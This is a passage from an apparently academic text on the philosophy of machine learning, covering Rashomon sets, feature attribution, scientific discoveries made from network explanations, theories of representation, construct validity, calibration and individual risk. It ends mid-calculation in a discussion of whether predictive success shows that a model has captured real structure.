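The result is an association, so it doesn't show whether tutoring students in Portuguese would improve their maths. A third factor, such as help at home, might raise both grades. Giving every student the same Portuguese grade and averaging the predictions was the wrong way to describe the data, but it does estimate a causal effect if the network's other inputs account for every common cause of the two grades and the Portuguese grade affects none of those inputs. Nobody can learn from the network whether these stronger assumptions hold, which is consistent with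 Oh and Jin's argument.

### Many models for the same data

The Rashomon set gives a concrete reason to doubt that a good model has found the structure of a phenomenon. For a small tolerance ε, it contains every candidate whose risk is close to the lowest achievable:

{h : R(h) ≤ R(best) + ε}

Breiman took the name from a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If the models in the set work in different ways, they can't all work the way the phenomenon does, and their accuracy doesn't show which of them, if any, do.

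In the bank example, applicants always give the same answer about having a job (x₁) and receiving payslips (x₂). The models h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂ therefore agree on every applicant in the records and have the same risk. A faithful explanation of h₁ refers to the job, while one of h₂ refers to the payslips. If the bank happened to train h₂, it might conclude from the explanation that receiving payslips makes people repay their loans.

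Three independent researchers, Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads, turn this into a theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility*. They consider three properties that people might want from a ranking of inputs by importance:

- It is faithful if it puts one input above another whenever the model relies on the first input more.
- It is stable if it stays the same whichever of the good models someone happens to train.
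- It is complete if it always puts one of any two inputs above the other.

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in the bank's case. A complete ranking must put either the job or the payslips higher. If it puts the job higher and is stable, it must do the same for h₂. But h₂ ignores the job, so a faithful ranking of h₂ must put the payslips higher. If the ranking puts the payslips higher, the same contradiction arises with h₁.

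The proof works even if the inputs aren't identical, as long as one good model relies more on the first and another relies more on the second. This is bound to happen if swapping the two inputs would leave the population unchanged and the set of candidates includes the swapped version of every model. Swapping the inputs in a model that relies more on the first then gives an equally accurate model that relies more on the second. But correlation between the inputs isn't enough to guarantee this. If some people with jobs received no payslips, one of the two answers might predict repayment better, and with enough data all the best models might rely on it more.

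The researchers also estimate how unevenly a single model can use two correlated inputs. In gradient boosting, a common method that adds up many small decision trees, each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. If two inputs carry much the same information, using one in the first tree leaves less for the other to explain. In an idealised calculation, the input used first appears in 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as the other, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.9 this is 5.3 times as many. In their simulations the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees, so the formula greatly overstates the effect there.

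They report that rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public data sets they surveyed. That figure depends on which data sets they included and what they counted as unstable. Any reader can check the theorem's proof without relying on the survey.

Their remedy is to train many models, for example 25, and average the importance scores. Inputs that can substitute for each other then get roughly equal scores, so they tie in the ranking. This gives up completeness. The average also doesn't describe the one model a bank uses, so it wouldn't help a rejected applicant. It suits a scientist better, because a tie correctly shows that the data can't separate the two inputs. But it doesn't show whether jobs, payslips or something else makes people repay.

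The method for the school grades is less exposed to this problem. Since h₁ and h₂ give the same outputs for every applicant in the records, any average over real applicants is the same for both. More generally, models close to the ideal one must yield similar answers to the questions Freiesleben and colleagues allow. The models can still differ in their outputs for applicants who don't exist and in how they calculate their outputs.

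### Three discoveries and how people checked them

Explanations of networks have nevertheless led to discoveries. One is the theorem about knots, which began with the inputs that mattered most to a network. The first conjecture that Davies and colleagues drew from these inputs, in 2021, was that for some constants c₁ and c₂, every knot of the relevant kind satisfies

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

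where σ(K) is again the knot's signature and vol(K) its volume. Several large data sets supported this, but the mathematicians then constructed knots that violated it. They changed the right-hand side and proved the new version.

Without the proof as an outside check, the researchers might have kept a false conjecture that agreed with all their data, because the knots that contradicted it were unlike those they had sampled.

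DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. In a study published in 2025, Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn from its internal representations. They looked for directions in the network's activations that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They treated these directions as concepts, and kept the ones that seemed new compared with human games and that they could teach to a weaker version of the network. Four leading grandmasters tried positions that illustrated these concepts and then studied AlphaZero's choices. All four did better on the new positions they tried afterward.

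The study tested whether the grandmasters could apply what they had learned to positions they hadn't studied. An answer counted as correct if it matched the move AlphaZero would play, so the improvement shows that the grandmasters got better at predicting AlphaZero. This is good evidence that the concepts describe something about the program. Separate evidence that its moves are good comes mainly from its results against other strong programs. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games and lost 6. These results don't guarantee that every move in the study was best, and with only four players, some of the improvement may have come from practice with this type of puzzle.

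The third discovery came from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In 2018 Poplin and colleagues at Google reported a network that predicted a person's sex from such a photograph with an AUC of 0.97. Eye doctors had not known this was possible. Maps of the network's attention mostly highlighted the optic disc, the blood vessels and the macula. These are the main landmarks in any photograph of a retina, so the maps did little to explain what differed between men and women.

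In 2023, Delavari and colleagues trained their own network, studied maps of what it relied on, and wrote down 14 hypotheses about how male and female retinas differ. They then measured these features in photographs from a separate data set and found nine of the differences. Five of the nine appeared again in another new set. Male eyes had longer blood vessels with more branches, for example, and a darker area around the optic disc. Eye doctors who had done no better than chance at telling the sexes apart improved after learning about these features.

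Researchers checked the hypotheses by measuring the eyes directly, without using the network. Nine of the 14 hypotheses failed at one stage or the other, so it would have been risky to publish them based on the maps alone. The five that passed both stages describe real differences in the eyes measured, but the network may have used other differences as well, or instead. The measurements also don't explain why male eyes have longer vessels. To find out whether hormones or eye size is responsible, researchers would have to measure those too, or follow people whose hormone levels change.

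## What it means for a learned model to represent something

The retina network led researchers to five real differences between male and female eyes. Whether it represented those differences may depend on the meaning of "represent", a word that people who study learned models use in two ways. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, calls them functional and relational. A functional representation is a state inside a system that stands for something and plays a role in how the system works. A relational representation is a model that stands for a target system, as a scale model stands for a bridge.

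The network for classifying photographs of moles that Esteva and colleagues published in 2017 is a useful test for both. Its input is a photograph of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 268,203 numbers, and its output is a diagnosis.

### States that do a job inside a network

Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, describes functional representations as entities inside a cognitive system that stand for other things, often outside it. Cognitive scientists use them to explain how a person, animal or machine manages a task. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions that many philosophers accept and applies them to neural networks. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if:

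1. the activations carry information about the property
2. the network uses this information to perform its task
3. the activations could misrepresent the property for some input

Suppose the activation along one direction in a middle layer of the mole classifier is usually high when a mole has a ragged edge. The direction then carries information about the edge, because knowing the activation makes it possible to guess the edge's shape better than chance. If removing only that information makes the classifier worse at recognising melanoma, the classifier uses it. If a hair across a smooth mole makes the activation high, and later layers respond as they would to a ragged mole, the direction has misrepresented the edge.

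A network can carry information without using it, as the staircase network did when its idle third unit copied a switch. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and Kriegeskorte, 2026) adds that the information may not even be in a usable format. The pixels contain all the information the classifier receives about a mole's edge, but no weighted sum of them would separate ragged moles from smooth ones. If a weighted sum of a layer's activations can separate them, that layer has made the information usable. Researchers have to intervene on the activations to show that later layers use it, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out.

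Misrepresentation is harder to explain, because a correlation can't be wrong. Fred Dretske argued that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A fuel gauge that reads "full" on an empty tank is wrong because people installed it to indicate the fuel level. Dretske thought that learning can also give a state such a function, if the state comes to control behaviour because of what it indicates. Training could give the ragged-edge direction this function by strengthening its connections to the output because they help to identify melanoma.

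Shea (2018) argues in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that what a state of a system represents depends on which of the state's relations to the world explain the system's success at its tasks. These are the tasks that evolution, learning or a similar process has shaped the system to perform. The relation may be a correlation or a match between two structures, as when a rat's brain contains a map of its surroundings.

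These theories can differ on what a state represents, even for the same wiring and outputs. Suppose doctors often put a ruler beside moles that worry them, and a direction in the classifier is strong whenever the picture contains a ruler. Detecting rulers helps the classifier only because they accompany worrying moles, so on Shea's approach the direction seems to represent worrying moles. It would then misrepresent a harmless mole that has a ruler beside it. A philosopher who goes by what triggers the direction would say that it correctly represents a ruler and that the error arises in the later layers.

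It can also be unclear what a network's task is. Harding notes that language models often go through several stages of training with different objectives. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* adds that a state may look mistaken to an outside observer even when the model predicts the next word well. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third condition, partly because calling a state a representation or a misrepresentation doesn't by itself explain success or failure. But people often explain a network's errors by saying that it misrepresents something. In one of Harding's invented examples, a network rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if a state can be wrong about a word.

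The mole classifier might meet all three conditions without helping anyone understand melanoma. Kieval points out in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that the network uses its internal states and human inquirers do not.

### Models that stand for a target

An engineer can load a scale model of a bridge until it bends and draw conclusions about the real one. Philosophers call this surrogative inference, which means using a model to reason about a target system. They disagree about what makes a model suitable for such inference.

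On the similarity account, which Ronald Giere and Michael Weisberg defend in different versions, a model represents its target if the two are similar enough in the respects that matter to the model's users. The mole classifier does badly by this standard, because it adds and multiplies numbers, whereas a melanoma grows by cell division. Its inputs are also distorted copies of the doctors' photographs, and Tamir and Shech argue that such distortions can make the network a worse representation. The copies may preserve most of what a doctor looks for, but that wouldn't show that anything in the later calculations resembles a mole.

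James Nguyen's interpretive account replaces resemblance with a key, a rule that turns facts about the model into claims about the target. The model represents the target accurately if the claims are true. Nguyen compares an ordinary photograph of Barack Obama with one whose colours are inverted. The inverted photograph looks less like him, but someone who knows about the inversion can learn the same things from both. Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* applies this account to the mole classifier. One key turns the list of numbers back into a picture, and another allows for the resizing. Unlike inverting colours, though, shrinking a picture removes details that no key can restore.

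Deflationary accounts deny that any relation of this kind explains how people learn from models. They emphasize the practice of drawing inferences about the target instead. Mauricio Suárez defends one version. In another, Khalifa, Millson and Risjord say that a model is a scientific representation only if it gives justified answers to questions about its target. They list five things that scientists must secure, and the table shows how each applies to the mole classifier.

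| Requirement | Meaning | Mole classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | A conclusion follows from the model | Doctors read off the diagnosis |
| Characterisation | The model's parts have a meaning in terms of the target | Only the input and output do |
| Relevance | The model, so interpreted, can answer the question | Appearance is known to be evidence of melanoma |
| Measurement | Scientists can justify their measurements and the model's values | Photographs with diagnoses |
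| No defeaters | No known fact undermines the conclusion | Doubtful for dark skin, which was rare in the training images |

### Whether the parameters mean anything

Boge, who distinguished how-opacity from what-opacity, doubts that a network's parameters mean anything about the target. He contrasts networks with traditional equations, such as the one for a weight bouncing on a spring:

x″ + γx′ + ω²x = 0

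Here x is the weight's position, γ reflects friction and ω sets how fast the weight bounces. The same equation can describe a chemical whose concentration rises and falls. In that case x is the concentration, and γ and ω also change meaning.

Boge's example network computes the same rule as the staircase light. An output of 1 means that the light is on if the inputs are switches, or that exactly one statement is true if the inputs are statements. But the weights, such as the −2 in network A, have no meaning under either reading. Training sets them to whatever values reduce the loss, and nobody decides what they stand for.

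Researchers have found units in image networks that respond to edges or colours, which seems to count against Boge's view. He replies that models are tools for people to think with, so talk of a model inside the network is a metaphor until someone interprets those units and builds a model out of them. For the same reason, he thinks Sullivan's appeal to link uncertainty doesn't fully explain why accurate predictions may bring no understanding. Scientists need concepts to describe a mechanism before they can look for evidence of it, and the network doesn't supply those concepts.

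This is a fair description of how people use most networks, but it doesn't show that parameters can never have a meaning. Nanda's team found a meaning for the weights of their modular addition network, though only after training and for a task they already understood.

### Meaning at the two ends

Duede thinks that networks do represent their targets, because people choose the inputs and outputs to stand for measured quantities, such as a person's height in centimetres. He then considers how detailed the representation is. In a fine-grained model, most of the parts have a meaning. Google's line is fine-grained, since its input and its slope both describe cars. In a highly idealised model, many parts have no counterpart in the target. For example, physicists have simulated fluids with particles that hop around a grid in discrete time steps. The overall flow can be realistic even though real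 water has no grid.

Duede classes networks as highly idealised because he finds no good argument that their hidden layers are fine-grained. Some researchers argue that each layer combines simple concepts into more complex ones. In 2018 Jha and colleagues studied a network that predicts a material's formation enthalpy, the heat absorbed or released when it forms, from the elements it contains. They reported that the first layer grouped elements by their place in the periodic table and that later layers reflected interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry.

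Duede objects that this assumes what it is supposed to prove. The mathematics guarantees only that each layer is a function of the layer before it. If that makes a layer represent anything, it represents the previous layer, just as a photograph of a painting of an orchard represents the painting. He accepts that the photograph could still contain information about the orchard. But image networks can change their answer after a change to the input image that people can't see, which suggests that their layers don't pass on information as reliably.

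Others compare image networks to the brain's visual system, where successive layers of cells detect increasingly complex shapes. Duede replies that the visual system has roughly ten times as much feedback as forward flow, and the networks have nothing equivalent. Another suggestion is that the meanings are spread over many units, which makes them hard to find. Duede responds that retraining the network would then change what every unit contributes, so there is no reason to expect any single unit to have its own meaning.

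These replies are convincing about single units but less so about directions, which can keep their meaning when the contribution of each unit changes. Jha's team also observed in the activations that the first layer grouped elements by their place in the periodic table, rather than assuming it. To show that the grouping is a functional representation, they would have to alter it and check whether the predictions changed as expected. Duede is right that nobody should take such meanings for granted, but researchers can establish them for a particular network.

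### Networks as toy models

Sullivan also calls networks highly idealised but is more optimistic about what people can learn from them. She compares them to toy models such as Schelling's checkerboard. Nguyen argues that the board represents real cities, given the right key, even though moving on the board costs nothing, institutional racism doesn't exist there and people care only about having similar neighbours. Segregation is inevitable on the board, and the key turns this into the weaker claim that a city is susceptible to segregation if its residents have mild preferences about their neighbours' race.

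Sullivan applies the same pattern to the mole classifier. An explanation method such as SHAP first identifies the features behind a diagnosis. A key then turns "the network relied on these differences in pigment" into "moles with these differences may be melanomas". Most of the weights can mean nothing, as long as people can interpret such high-level facts about the network.

Schelling wrote the rule that moves the coins, so he knew what produced the pattern on the board. But nobody wrote the mole classifier's rule, and an explanation method may describe it incorrectly. If it does, the key would turn a false statement about the network into a claim about moles. Sullivan accepts that explanation methods can fail and that the right key for a given network may be unknown.

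The interpretive account must also limit which keys people may use. Sutter's team showed that a flexible enough map can match any network to any algorithm. Similarly, a flexible enough key could turn any network's outputs into true claims about moles, but the knowledge would be in the key rather than in the network.

Sullivan also addresses readers who reject the interpretive account. She argues that even if networks don't represent their targets, they can still help people understand possibilities, and that they fail to provide understanding when their idealisations fail. She leaves open what counts as failure. A plausible example would be a network that relies on rulers in photographs to classify moles, because rulers don't make moles cancerous.

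### Theory built into the network

Kieval replies that scientists reason about toy models by interpreting their parts. They take a coin to be a resident and a square to be a home, and work out what would happen if the residents' preferences changed. People who use an ordinary network put in a photograph, read the output and draw a conclusion about the mole without interpreting the network's parts. In his view, probes and activation patching don't supply this interpretation, because researchers use them to explain the network and not its target.

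Kieval concludes that, on accounts that require a mapping between model and target, including Sullivan's, ordinary networks don't represent their targets. Deflationary accounts face a dilemma. If they require characterisation, ordinary networks don't represent their targets on these accounts either. If they don't require it, almost any use of one thing to draw conclusions about another counts as representation, which makes the idea trivial. Kieval notes that Suárez could accept the second option.

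Kieval's own solution is that designers can build knowledge of the target into a network's structure. He calls this indirect characterisation. One of his examples is the protein model AlphaFold 2. Distances in space obey the triangle inequality:

d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C)

If amino acid A is 4 ångströms from B, and B is 5 ångströms from C, then A can't be more than 9 ångströms from C. AlphaFold's designers arranged its calculations around such triangles, which encourages consistent distances but doesn't guarantee them. Kieval argues that constraints like this give scientists some reason to believe that the network has learned real structure, even if they can't say what its internal states mean.

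The triangle inequality is weak evidence of this, because it holds for any three points in space. It rules out impossible shapes but doesn't favour the protein's correct shape over the many wrong ones. Generic designs are also hard to separate from theory-based ones. The mole classifier uses Inception-v3, a design for ordinary photographs, which is based on the assumption that a pattern looks the same wherever it appears in the picture. That is true of moles, but it is hardly a theory of melanoma. Kieval says in one place that networks represent only when their design encodes theory. Elsewhere he makes a claim that is easier to defend, that generic designs merely give weaker support.

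### A lucky table and a built-in symmetry

Two artificial cases help separate these positions. In the first, someone numbers 20 moles and tosses a coin to label each one 1 for cancer or 0 for harmless. Suppose all 20 labels happen to be right, which has about a one in a million chance.

In the second, a network predicts the energy of a pair of atoms. Rotating the pair in empty space doesn't change its energy, so the designers give the network only the distance between the atoms. Atoms at (0, 0) and (3, 4) are 5 units apart. A quarter turn moves the second atom to (−4, 3), which is still 5 units away, so the network must predict the same energy.

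| Position | Lucky table | Network with the symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Matches the outcomes but not the disease | Shares a real feature of its target |
| Interpretive (Sullivan) | Gives 20 true claims | Gives a true claim about turning, and others if its energies are right |
| Deflationary, with all five requirements | Does not represent, since nothing justifies the entries | Still lacks a full characterisation |
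| Boge | Only the labels people chose have meaning | The distance has a meaning but the weights don't |
| Duede | Represents, and every entry has a meaning | Represents, but is still highly idealised |
| Kieval | Has no theory behind it | Represents, by indirect characterisation |

The table of coin tosses is a problem for anyone who thinks that accurate representation is enough for knowledge. With the key "1 means cancer", all its entries are true, but nobody should act on them. An interpretive philosopher can reply that a model's accuracy is separate from whether people have reason to trust it. The table is also fine-grained by Duede's standard, since one can say what every entry means. A model can therefore be easy to interpret part by part and still contain nothing about how its target works. The table also has no functional representations of cancer, because no learning process connected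 its entries to the moles.

The symmetrical network has the opposite weakness. It obeys the symmetry even with random weights, when its energies are nonsense. The designers already knew this fact about the atoms and built it in, so the network didn't have to learn it. The constraint can also be wrong. In an electric field, the energy of a pair with opposite charges at its two ends depends on which way the pair points, and this network couldn't represent that however much it was trained.

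A network without the constraint could learn nearly the same symmetry from examples of atoms in many positions. Researchers could test this by rotating new pairs of atoms and checking whether the network's predictions stayed the same. If they did, that would be direct evidence that the network respects the symmetry, and there seems to be no reason to give this evidence less weight than knowing that someone built the symmetry in.

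## What a single output refers to

Philosophers who disagree about whether a network's weights mean anything mostly agree that its output does, because people choose what the output stands for when they label the training examples. Training fits the model to those labels, even if people later describe its predictions as something else.

Some labels record something that people can measure without the model. If a model predicts 14 °C for tomorrow, anyone can check the prediction with a thermometer, and two good thermometers will give nearly the same reading.

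Other targets exist only because someone chose a way to label them. A bank that wants to predict creditworthiness must decide what counts as failing to repay. A borrower who always pays 40 days late has failed to repay if the bank's limit is 30 days, but not if it is 90. A network that classifies emotions from faces may have been trained on photographs that other people labelled "angry" or "sad". Its output predicts how those people would label a face. It could match every test label and still be wrong about how the people in the photographs felt, because the same kind of labeller supplied the test labels.

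The difference is one of degree. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) points out that even measuring height involves decisions, such as whether to count hair and shoes. Records of height can also be systematically wrong. On dating websites, men exaggerate their height more often and by more than women do. A ruler can expose that error, but nothing comparable exists for creditworthiness.

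### Construct validity

Jacobs and Wallach borrow their terms from the social sciences. A construct is something people can't observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. Researchers measure it using a proxy, which is something they can observe, such as income. Construct validity is how well the measurement captures the construct. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, which the table applies to income as a measure of socioeconomic status.

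| Aspect | Question | Income as a proxy for status |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A chief executive ranks above a barista |
| Content | Do they cover everything relevant and nothing else? | Income leaves out wealth, education and occupation |
| Convergent | Do they agree with accepted measures? | Only partly, if those measures include wealth |
| Discriminant | Do they track something else instead? | A perfect match with gender would be a warning |
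| Predictive | Do they predict related facts that didn't go into them? | They should help to predict what people buy |
| Hypothesis | Do they fit what people already know about the construct? | Lower income goes with worse health, but not for students from rich families |
| Consequential | What happens when people use them? | A grant for poor students might go to rich ones with low incomes |

The results should also be repeatable. Many American school districts score teachers by changes in their students' test results. One New York teacher with 26 years of experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the scores were probably measuring something else.

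Testing a model on held-out cases doesn't answer the questions in the table, because those cases have the same kind of label as the training cases. For example, COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would still miss every crime that didn't lead to an arrest, and would count false arrests as crimes.

### Cost in place of need

The best-known failure of this kind involves a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra help with complex conditions. The programmes were meant for the patients with the greatest need, but need is hard to measure, so the algorithm predicted each patient's future health-care costs instead.

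*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Black patients had less access to care, so less money had been spent on them than on equally ill white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm could have predicted costs very accurately and still had this fault. Its target function f was the relationship between a patient's records and their costs, and h would then have approximated f well. A larger network or more data would have brought h closer to the wrong f. A faithful explanation might have shown that a patient scored low because of low past costs, but a reader would recognize the problem only if they knew that the score was supposed to measure need.

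Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the scores with signs of illness that the algorithm wasn't trained to predict. They could do this because medical records contain other evidence of need. Someone checking a network that classifies emotions may have only another set of labels to compare its outputs with.

A more recent case is the use of language models as judges to grade text that other models produce. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to these grades. Suppose a judge scores answers for helpfulness but tends to prefer long ones. Its scores might be perfectly repeatable, and averaging over thousands of answers wouldn't remove the error, because it is systematic. Comparing the judge with human graders would help only if the humans didn't share the preference. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents,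 reports that construct validity still gets limited attention in AI evaluation.

### Calibration

Even if everyone accepts the label, it isn't obvious what a prediction such as "70% risk of a heart attack" means for one person. The person will either have one or not, and nobody can observe the 70%.

People can check such numbers over many cases. Write pᵢ for the prediction for person i, and yᵢ for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, calls predictions calibrated on a set of cases if

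p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ = y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ

In the more common, narrower sense, a model is calibrated if the event happens to about 70% of the people it gives a 70% chance, and likewise for every other probability.

Calibration is useful to anyone who faces many similar cases. An insurer with 1,000 customers who each have a calibrated 2% risk can plan for 20 claims without knowing who will make them.

A forecaster can also be calibrated without knowing much. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, imagines a place where it rains only on odd days. A forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated, and so is one who always correctly says 100% or 0%. If we check only the odd days, the first forecaster fails and the second still passes. Calibration on more sets of cases is therefore a stricter requirement.

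### Four groups of 25

Suppose 100 people differ in two features, X and Y, which divide them into four groups of 25. The last four columns show the predictions of four models that differ in which features they use.

| Group | X | Y | Events | X alone | Y alone | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 20 (80%) | 70% | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | yes | no | 15 (60%) | 70% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
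| 3 | no | yes | 10 (40%) | 30% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 4 | no | no | 5 (20%) | 30% | 40% | 20% | 50% |

All four models are calibrated. The model that uses X alone assigns a probability of 70% to each of the 50 people in groups 1 and 2, and 35 of them have the event. The model that uses Y alone assigns 40% to each of the 50 people in groups 2 and 4, and 20 of them have it.

Ana is in group 2, so her risk is 70%, 40%, 60% or 50%, depending on the model. If her hospital operates on everyone above 50%, she would have surgery under the model that uses X but not under the one that uses Y.

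This is the reference class problem. Ana belongs to many classes of people, and the event has a different frequency in each, so we need a way to determine which frequency applies to her. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* quotes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's answer, which is to use the narrowest class with suitable statistics. For Ana that is group 2, so her risk would be 60%.

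The models' errors also support this answer, since the average squared error is lowest with both features (0.20, compared with 0.21 with X alone, 0.24 with Y alone and 0.25 with neither). But a third feature might split group 2 into the 15 people who have the event and the 10 who don't, and Ana's risk would then be 100% or 0%. Adding more features shrinks the class until it contains only Ana, which leaves no statistics on which to base her risk.

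Sometimes neither class is narrower than the other. Dawid gives the example of Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. One could estimate his chance of failing from how often he fails exams in general, or from how often other students fail this one. Both are reasonable, but the estimates will usually differ. Combining them is possible in principle, but Dawid says it takes advanced mathematics.

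Real models disagree in the same way. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) describes how researchers trained 59,400 models to diagnose ovarian cancer, using real and synthetic data, and applied them all to the same 100 patients. The estimates for individual patients varied widely, even among models that did well on the whole population. One would expect this from a large Rashomon set. The limited number of training cases could matter much less than how researchers built the models, how they took the measurements and which population the data came from.

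### Whether Ana has a risk of her own

Dawid holds that objective individual risks don't exist. A risk is relative to the information someone takes into account, so 70% is right for a doctor who knows only X, and 60% is right for one who knows both features. These figures are consistent because the second doctor gives people with X a risk of either 80% or 60%, which average 70%. Dawid treats a risk as the odds at which a person would bet, and says others should trust that person's numbers if those numbers have matched the outcomes in many earlier cases.

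He also proved that two forecasters' predictions must get closer and closer together over an endless series of cases if both use the same information and are calibrated on every set of cases that this information can pick out. This doesn't give Ana a definite risk, though it may seem to, because either forecaster could change the prediction for her, or for any finite number of people, and still meet the condition.

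Höltgen also argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method, not a property of the event. The method includes choices about what to measure and how to turn the measurements into a number. Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, presumably from data on women with the same gene mutation. Höltgen thinks she was right to call this her own risk, as long as she understood that it depended on the method.

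Höltgen concludes that the reference class problem isn't really a problem, because people can choose a method that is calibrated on the cases they care about. This works for the insurer, but it is less helpful to Ana, who has to decide about one operation and wants to know which of four calibrated numbers to act on. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) makes the related objection that a group's probability isn't relevant to a particular person just because that person belongs to the group. Ana can prefer 60% because it uses more information, but that reason doesn't come from calibration alone.

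Ana might instead have a true risk that nobody can discover. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) consider this possibility in *Outcome Indistinguishability* without endorsing it. Everyone in group 2 might have a probability of 60%, or 15 of them might have a probability of 100% and the other 10 a probability of 0%. Either could have produced the 15 events in the records. If no measurement can distinguish the 15 from the 10, more data of the same kind wouldn't help determine which is true.

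Dwork and colleagues therefore propose a standard defined without reference to true risks. For each person, a computer simulates an outcome, using the model's prediction as the probability of the event. A tester then receives either the real or the simulated outcomes. The model passes if no tester from a given set behaves noticeably differently on the two. The model that uses X alone would pass against testers who see only X. A tester who also sees Y could distinguish real from simulated outcomes given enough cases, because the event happens to 70% of group 2 in the simulated outcomes and 60% in the real ones.

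The test gets stricter as testers learn more about the model. They might see only outcomes, see the predictions too, run the model on anyone they choose, or read its code. Dwork and colleagues show that when testers see the predictions, passing is essentially the same as being calibrated within each of many overlapping groups. They also show that the stricter tests require more of a model, and argue that courts using risk scores should at least let auditors run the program, because past predictions alone aren't enough.

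### Reconciling two models

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, agree that data can't reveal individual probabilities, but they show that two people who accept the same data needn't go on disagreeing about most of them. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Find the people for whom the two models' predictions differ by more than some tolerance.
2. Separate those for whom the first model's prediction is higher from those for whom the second's is.
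3. In each set, compare both models' average predictions with how often the event happened. The averages differ by more than the tolerance, so at least one of them must be wrong by more than half of it.
4. Take the worst mismatch, counting both its size and the number of people affected, and shift that model's predictions for the whole set by the amount of the error.
5. Repeat until the models disagree about very few people.

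Each correction lowers the model's average squared error by

(share of people in the set) × (size of the correction)²

The error can't fall below zero, so the process has to end.

With a tolerance of 20 points, the model that uses X alone and the model that uses Y alone disagree too much in groups 2 and 3, where their predictions differ by 30 points. In group 2 the event happened to 60%, so the Y model's prediction of 40% is further off than the X model's 70%. The procedure therefore raises the Y model's prediction to 60%, which lowers that model's error by 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01. It also lowers the Y model's prediction for group 3 from 60% to 40%, for a similar reason. The models are now within 10 points of each other in every group, and Ana's predicted risk is 70% or 60%, depending on the model.

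If the tolerance then drops to 5 points, the two models disagree again, because the X model gives groups 1 and 2 a risk of 70% and the corrected Y model gives them 60%. The event happened to 70% of the people in those two groups combined, so the Y model's prediction rises to 70% for both. Its prediction for groups 3 and 4 falls to 30% in the same way, and the two models then agree exactly about everyone.

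The models agree on 70% for Ana, but the rate in her group is 60%. The last correction made the Y model more accurate on average but less accurate for group 2. Anyone could reopen the dispute by introducing the model that uses both features, and two more corrections would then give each group its own rate. Roth and colleagues say that their procedure guarantees agreement but not truth, because it stops when the available models agree.

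The procedure needs data that neither model was trained on, but the amount doesn't depend on how complex the models are. The corrected model may also fall outside the original set of candidates. Roth and colleagues argue that accurate models can seem to disagree permanently because people usually search only among models of one type, such as shallow decision trees, and a better model may be of another type.

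They discuss the objection that two models may agree about 99% of people, but this doesn't help a man called Kasey, who is among the other 1%. They reply that few people are in his position, so a court or hospital can send these cases to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction is better for the person. This policy is sensible, but it doesn't determine Kasey's risk.

The guarantee also requires both sides to accept the same data as representative of the people they care about. Two hospitals with different patients may have no such data, and the ovarian cancer experiment suggests that such differences matter a great deal. Both sides must also accept the same label. Two algorithms that predict health-care costs could agree about every patient and still overlook people whose illnesses nobody had paid to treat.

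## Whether predictive success shows that a model has captured real structure

Even if a model's label is the right one and its predictions are very accurate, people can still ask why it predicts so well. Many think it must have captured something about how the world works. Their reasoning can be put in three steps:

1. Some learned models predict remarkably well, including in cases unlike any single training example.
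2. The best explanation is that they represent the relevant structure of their targets.
3. So they probably do represent it.

Treating a model's predictive success as evidence that it has captured real structure is a new use of the no-miracles argument, which goes back to a short passage by Hilary Putnam in 1975. Scientific realists hold that successful theories are approximately true, even about things nobody can observe. They argue that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle.

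The philosopher Darrell Rowbottom and his colleagues developed a version of the argument from predictive success for AI systems, with AlphaFold 2 as their example. In a competition that compared predicted protein shapes with measured ones, AlphaFold 2's median error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the runner-up. Rowbottom and his colleagues think this accuracy would be very surprising if AlphaFold 2 systematically misrepresented proteins.

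One might object that training explains a model's predictive success, because it keeps whatever predicts well. One reply is that strict selection explains why the finalists at Wimbledon are all good, but explaining what makes a particular finalist good requires mentioning something like technique or fitness. Similarly, AlphaFold's training history explains how it became accurate, but not what about the finished network makes it accurate.

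### How strong the argument is

Besides the premise that accurate representation makes success likely, the argument depends on how many systems represent their targets accurately and how often the others succeed. Rowbottom's team estimate how many are accurate from the share of all the systems, accurate or not, that succeed.

Suppose that 90% of systems with the right structure succeed, that 10% of the others do, and that 30% succeed overall. If p is the share with the right structure, then

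0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.3

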